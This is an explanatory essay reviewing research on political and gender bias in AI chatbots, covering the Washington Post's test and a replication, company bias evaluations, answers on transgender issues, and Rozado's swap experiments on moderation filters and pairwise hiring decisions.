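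The test's main weakness is its system prompt, which limited answers to 30 words in language suitable for a ninth-grader. Westwood and his colleagues had used the same instructions but allowed longer answers. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude can generally give more context when it discusses politics. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers.

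A self-published replication on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much these choices matter. It got similar results to the Post's with the same prompt, then removed the word limit, and then the whole system prompt. Finally, it excluded fringe questions, keeping only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources.

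| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original test | 80% | 43% |
| Replication, no word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Replication, no system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| Replication, no system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT gives one-sided answers in ordinary use. But under the Post's scoring, a model that always presented both sides would count as balanced even if it always recommended the left-wing policy.

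The replication's author dealt with this by having two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge each answer's overall leaning, including its framing, use of evidence and conclusion. Even without the system prompt and the fringe questions, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, though only 10.5 percent were solidly left. Claude's answers were 81.1 percent even-handed and 15.8 percent centre-left. These results suggest that GPT-5.5 has a mostly moderate left lean and that Claude has a much smaller one.

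### Could the facts explain the lean?

Some commentators do not see a left lean as a fault. Racket News' *Humans, Unite* quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias's reply to one study: "The most advanced technology in the world has progressive views". A more careful version of this argument is that models' answers reflect the evidence, which sometimes favours the left. The Decoder similarly notes that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus.

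Westwood and his co-authors reply that their topics tend to involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle. On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because "human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. People can agree on all the facts and still reject that argument. The reply is less convincing for tariffs, another of the 30 topics, because much of that debate concerns economic effects, on which there is evidence.

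The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 also counts against the idea that the facts alone explain the one-sidedness. In the Post's test, both models answered the same questions under the same word limit, yet Gemini included arguments from both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Unless Gemini was wrong to do so in most cases, the facts did not require GPT-5.5 to be one-sided. Gemini arguably was wrong in some cases, such as when it was the only one of the six models to offer an argument for conquering territory. Hall gives an older example of excessive balance from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society and it replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

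Surveys of readers can't fully separate bias from accuracy, since a correct answer may still look partisan. Hall suspects that some people would see bias even in a chatbot that said it was just giving the facts. He and his co-authors plan to test this with questions where the facts are clear.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI published its own method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* summarises the design. For each topic, OpenAI's researchers worded questions from five ideological perspectives, to see how charged wording affects the answers. A model then graded the answers for five faults:

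- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers ChatGPT's answers in general, most of which presumably have nothing to do with politics. Outside researchers ask only political questions, so their much higher figures do not contradict OpenAI's.

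Anthropic tests whether Claude is even-handed and has released its code so others can run the test. It also reports how often Claude acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. The replication of the Post's test broadly supports Anthropic's claim to treat political viewpoints equally, at least for Claude Opus 4.8. It gives less support to OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is objective by default.

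Hall considers both companies' tests serious work but objects that each company used its own models as judges. He argues that a model might fail to detect a bias it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. His research with Westwood and Grimmer supports the first concern, since the models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the American respondents.

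The same problem affects some of the outside studies, including Rozado's, which used GPT-4o mini, and the replication, which used newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. How serious it is depends on the task. When the Post had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort answers by whether they contained left-leaning or right-leaning arguments, it agreed with the reporter 98 percent of the time. Judging the overall slant of an answer is harder. People could judge the answers instead, but surveys with thousands of respondents are too expensive to repeat regularly. Hall suggests that companies occasionally survey small groups of users and train models to predict their judgements.

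## What the studies found on gender

Complaints that chatbots are biased on gender usually combine two questions. One is what chatbots say about gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. The other is whether they treat women and men alike, for instance when comparing job applicants. Researchers study the two with different experiments. A model could support transgender rights in every answer and still rate men and women identically.

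### What chatbots say about gender identity

General political quizzes contain little about gender identity. None of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test mentions it, and the closest ones concern homosexuality and whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. When Rozado summarised ChatGPT's answers to 15 tests in 2023, he listed abortion, gay marriage and "sexual liberation" but not transgender rights. A left-wing score on such tests is therefore almost no evidence of a model's position on gender identity, since models don't always combine opinions the way voters do.

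Grok is a clear exception. According to The Decoder, it leaned left overall in the Washington Post's 2026 test but gave only right-wing arguments on trans rights. That matches Elon Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that someone deliberately changed the model's output on at least some topics. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Post's 30-word limit may explain why Grok gave only one side, but not why it gave the right-wing one.

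Westwood, Grimmer and Hall included transgender rights among their 30 topics. They found a perceived left lean on 18 of the topics, but this overall result does not show whether transgender rights was one of them.

The data company Anomify asked AI models about gender directly. According to The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing...*, Anomify made models choose between two opposing statements in each of eight social and political categories, and ran every prompt 100 times per model. Almost all the models chose strong protection for the legal recognition of transgender rights, including access to medical transition. The repetition rules out a chance result, but it does not show whether different wording would have changed the answers, as it did when Röttger and colleagues reworded the Political Compass Test. The position also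 combined legal recognition with medical treatment, so a model could not support one without the other, as some people do.

Much of the public argument relies on far fewer than 100 runs. Gays Against Groomers, which The Advocate calls a far-right, anti-trans organisation, posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT refused to write a tweet condemning "gender affirming care" for minors (treatment that helps them transition). On the other side, the LGBT news site PinkNews also used a single request, which it put to seven chatbots for *We asked seven AI tools to list ‘pros and cons’ of transphobia* (2025). Gemini listed the perceived protection of single-sex spaces among the "pros", but added that this benefit was often "unsubstantiated".

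A single exchange shows that a chatbot can give a certain answer, but not how often it does so or whether it would also refuse the opposite request. To find out whether the refused tweet reflects a bias, someone would have to ask many times for tweets condemning the treatment and for tweets defending it, then compare the refusals. Repetition matters more on divisive subjects. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values* reports that models were less consistent on abortion than on the less controversial topic of women's rights. Moore, one of the researchers, concludes that people shouldn't ascribe values to the models on such topics. That goes a little too far, since answers can vary widely and still fall mostly on one side, but the inconsistency is a good reason to distrust screenshots.

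The best evidence that chatbots tend to support transgender people comes from researchers who think they don't support them well enough. In *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025) gave two models real questions about trans identity from Quora and analysed the replies from the viewpoint of the trans community. They used 825 questions and the late-2023 versions of ChatGPT and Llama, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026). Most of the questions were hostile to trans people, but most of the answers were supportive. This surprised the researchers, so they probably weren't just seeing the support they hoped to find.

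About 12 percent of the answers were openly transphobic by the team's standards. In one, the model described itself as a 60-year-old Black woman. The models handled simple questions well, such as how to use they/them pronouns, but had trouble describing medical treatment accurately. The researchers found subtler hostility in many more answers. Team members who were not transgender sometimes missed what their trans colleagues noticed, and the trans members sometimes disagreed with one another. The overall direction of the answers is therefore more certain than any count of the subtle cases.

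*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the replication of the Post's test, suggests one reason why a model would answer a hostile question supportively. Companies train their models hard to avoid bigotry. In web text, the most recognisable bigotry, including threats against LGBTQ people, often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinions, so the training may unintentionally teach a model to avoid both. The author offers this explanation as an opinion and did not test it.

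### Why people dispute the neutral answer

In 2022, ChatGPT told the UnHerd writer that "trans women are women". Whether that reply was biased depends on what kind of question "Is a trans woman a woman?" is.

Whether trans women are women is partly a factual question. People on both sides can usually agree that a particular trans woman was recorded as male at birth and regards herself as a woman, but they disagree about the definition of "woman". Some use the word to mean an adult of the female sex, and others include anyone whose gender identity is female. No measurement can establish which definition people should use. Values affect the choice because people care about what follows from it, such as who may compete in women's sport or what courtesy requires.

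People who define the word by sex would say ChatGPT stated a contested opinion as fact. They would expect a neutral reply to begin with biology and present the other usage as a point of view. But for people who define the word by identity, beginning with biology already takes a side, because it treats the definition by sex as the standard.

Setting out both definitions fits Rozado's rule that chatbots should be accurate about facts and neutral on questions of value, which in 2023 he said included gender roles. Scheuerman and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that "all sides" answers validate transphobia and that developers should move away from them. Their co-author Michael Ann DeVito told Northeastern University that chatbots give people a "false impression that this is an issue with multiple sides" when the science is settled. She points to very high satisfaction rates among people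 who have had gender-affirming procedures.

DeVito's argument is strongest on factual questions. If a user asks how patients feel after treatment, a chatbot should report the findings without inventing a balance. But satisfaction rates don't settle how to define "woman" or at what age treatment should be available, and opponents of treatment for minors also dispute the evidence. Rozado's rule works only after someone has separated factual questions from questions of value, and people disagree about which are which on this subject. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, also wants models to set out the main perspectives when values conflict and to say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming, but he calls deciding when evidence is settled "enormously difficult". Harrison reports that Hall also warned that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo.

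Because of this dispute, an answer that gave arguments for both definitions would count as balanced under the Post's scoring, but Scheuerman and colleagues might count it as harmful. *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025) also presents tools for finding answers that may harm transgender and nonbinary people. A model could do well on such a test and still seem partisan to conservatives, or do badly and seem balanced to them, without either that test or a test of balance being faulty.

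With pronouns, a chatbot often can't present both sides. Suppose a user asks it to correct a biography that calls a nonbinary person "they". The chatbot accepts the person's choice if it keeps the word, and rejects that choice if it changes the word to "he" as a correction. It could avoid pronouns entirely, but readers would notice, and some would object to that too.

### Insults about women and men

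Swap tests avoid most of these problems because researchers don't have to decide which answer is right. For his 2023 Manhattan Institute report, Rozado ran one on OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate program that scores text for hatefulness so that developers can block it. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make the same 6,764 sentences about each group, changing only the group's name.

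On average, the filter gave higher hate scores to sentences about women than to the same sentences about men. In Rozado's analysis, the choice between "women" and "men" accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the scores. The rest came from other differences between the sentences, such as the adjective. The filter also scored insults to transgender people higher than insults to cisgender (not transgender) people. Smaller and larger lists of adjectives gave similar results.

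Rozado concluded that the filter was often more protective of groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. But he found that it gave little protection to old people, poor people and people with little education, although many on the left would regard them as vulnerable. Sentences about "Blacks" also scored much higher than sentences about "African Americans". This suggests that the filter reacted partly to particular words, perhaps because some appear more often in abusive text. Whatever the cause, the filter treated women and men unequally. However, Rozado tested a filter from January 2023, not the opinions in ChatGPT's answers.

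Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, compared models' judgements of how harmful stereotypes are with people's judgements. The models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and those about social and economic status as less harmful. Rozado similarly found that the filter did little to protect the poor.

According to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), models that detect harmful speech are biased against the way gender-queer people write. A filter that is quick to detect insults could therefore, in principle, both shield transgender people from abuse and wrongly block their own posts. Rozado's sentences could reveal only the first of these effects.

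### Choosing between a woman and a man

In 2025 Rozado tested whether models favour women or men as job candidates, an experiment he described in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. He gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so the men and the women had the same qualifications overall. All 22 models chose women more often. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the experiment covered 70 professions.

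When Rozado added each candidate's gender to their résumé, the models' preference for women grew. The models slightly favoured candidates who listed their pronouns, and markedly favoured whichever résumé came first. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A more often. Larger models were no fairer, and neither were models that reasoned more before answering.

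When models rated résumés one at a time, however, they scored men and women almost equally. This may be because a preference too slight to change a score out of ten can still decide the outcome when a model must pick between two similar candidates. The pairwise result is therefore more relevant to employers who use a model to choose between candidates than to those who use it to score each applicant separately.

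Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) extended the method beyond hiring. He had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. In 12 of them the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and in the other 12 they lost something, such as a job or a home. Models had written the supporting documents. Each model saw 50 pairs of documents per scenario, each pair twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time. Of the 24,000 planned decisions about good outcomes, 23,983 were usable.

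| What the model saw | Women chosen | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, names and stated gender | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Good outcome, names only | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Bad outcome, names and stated gender | 48.7% | 51.3% |

The swapping makes it possible to say what 56.4 percent means. If a model ignored gender and judged consistently, the same document would win both times, and the woman and the man would each win once. Let W be the share of pairs in which the woman won both times, and M the share in which the man did. Then

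women's share = ½ + (W - M) / 2

so a share of 0.564 means that W - M = 0.128. For every 100 pairs, the woman won twice in about 13 more of them than the man did. That is a modest effect, but it would matter to an employer or a bank making thousands of decisions.

The preference for women was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 good-outcome scenarios. The two exceptions were choosing a patient for priority treatment and choosing one for an organ transplant. The only significant difference in the bad-outcome scenarios was that models more often blamed the man in a relationship conflict.

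The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their gender. In the good-outcome scenarios, the models chose the first-listed candidate 57.2 percent of the time. This can't explain the preference for women, because each pair appeared twice, once with the woman first and once with the man first. But it does complicate claims of fairness, because a model that always chose the first candidate would select women half the time and look fair while ignoring the evidence.

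Rozado tried only one remedy for the gender gap in this study, which was to delete the line that stated each person's gender. This removed only about a third of the gap, probably because first names still revealed gender. He recommends hiding such names too where possible, and averaging several decisions made with the candidates in random order. Hiding names is not enough by itself, because his "Candidate A" result shows that even a meaningless label can affect the choice. He also acknowledges that real applications may differ from ones written by models, for instance because men and women may describe their achievements differently.

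### Is a preference for women left-leaning?

Choosing women more often than equally qualified men is unequal treatment, and people can object to it without showing that it is also left-wing. Calling it left-leaning requires a further argument, usually that the left is more willing to favour disadvantaged groups, so a model that favours women has absorbed left-wing ideas.

Rozado's 2026 report offers a version of this argument. He distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike, from group fairness, which may mean treating people differently to make outcomes more equal. He suggests that a model trained on text that emphasises correcting past injustice might come to associate some groups with positive evaluations. He also lists other possible sources, including the people who write example answers, training data produced by earlier models, and system prompts. In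 City Journal he wrote that it was not yet clear whether some of the models' tendencies came from patterns in the training data that reflect the wider culture, including efforts to promote diversity.

His own results only partly fit the political explanation. A model that generally favoured disadvantaged groups should also have favoured ethnic minorities, but in a parallel experiment most models showed no significant difference between Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Across all the models, white candidates did slightly worse for good outcomes, but the difference was extremely small and disappeared when he removed the line stating ethnicity. The models also did not clearly spare women from bad outcomes. Since the women and men had the same documents, equal outcomes would have meant choosing women 50 percent of the time, not 56.4. Defending the extra 6.4 points as group fairness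 requires believing that women are owed compensation for disadvantages elsewhere.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes an experiment with fictitious applications in which models also modestly favoured women, supporting Rozado's finding. But it also describes work by Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that job advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task and the wording of the advertisement.

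Wilson and Caliskan reported a much larger racial effect in a 2024 audit, which *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises. They tested systems that search résumés by converting each text into numbers and looking for the closest match. These systems favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. An employer could use such a system to draw up a shortlist and a chatbot to choose from it, and the two might be biased in different directions.
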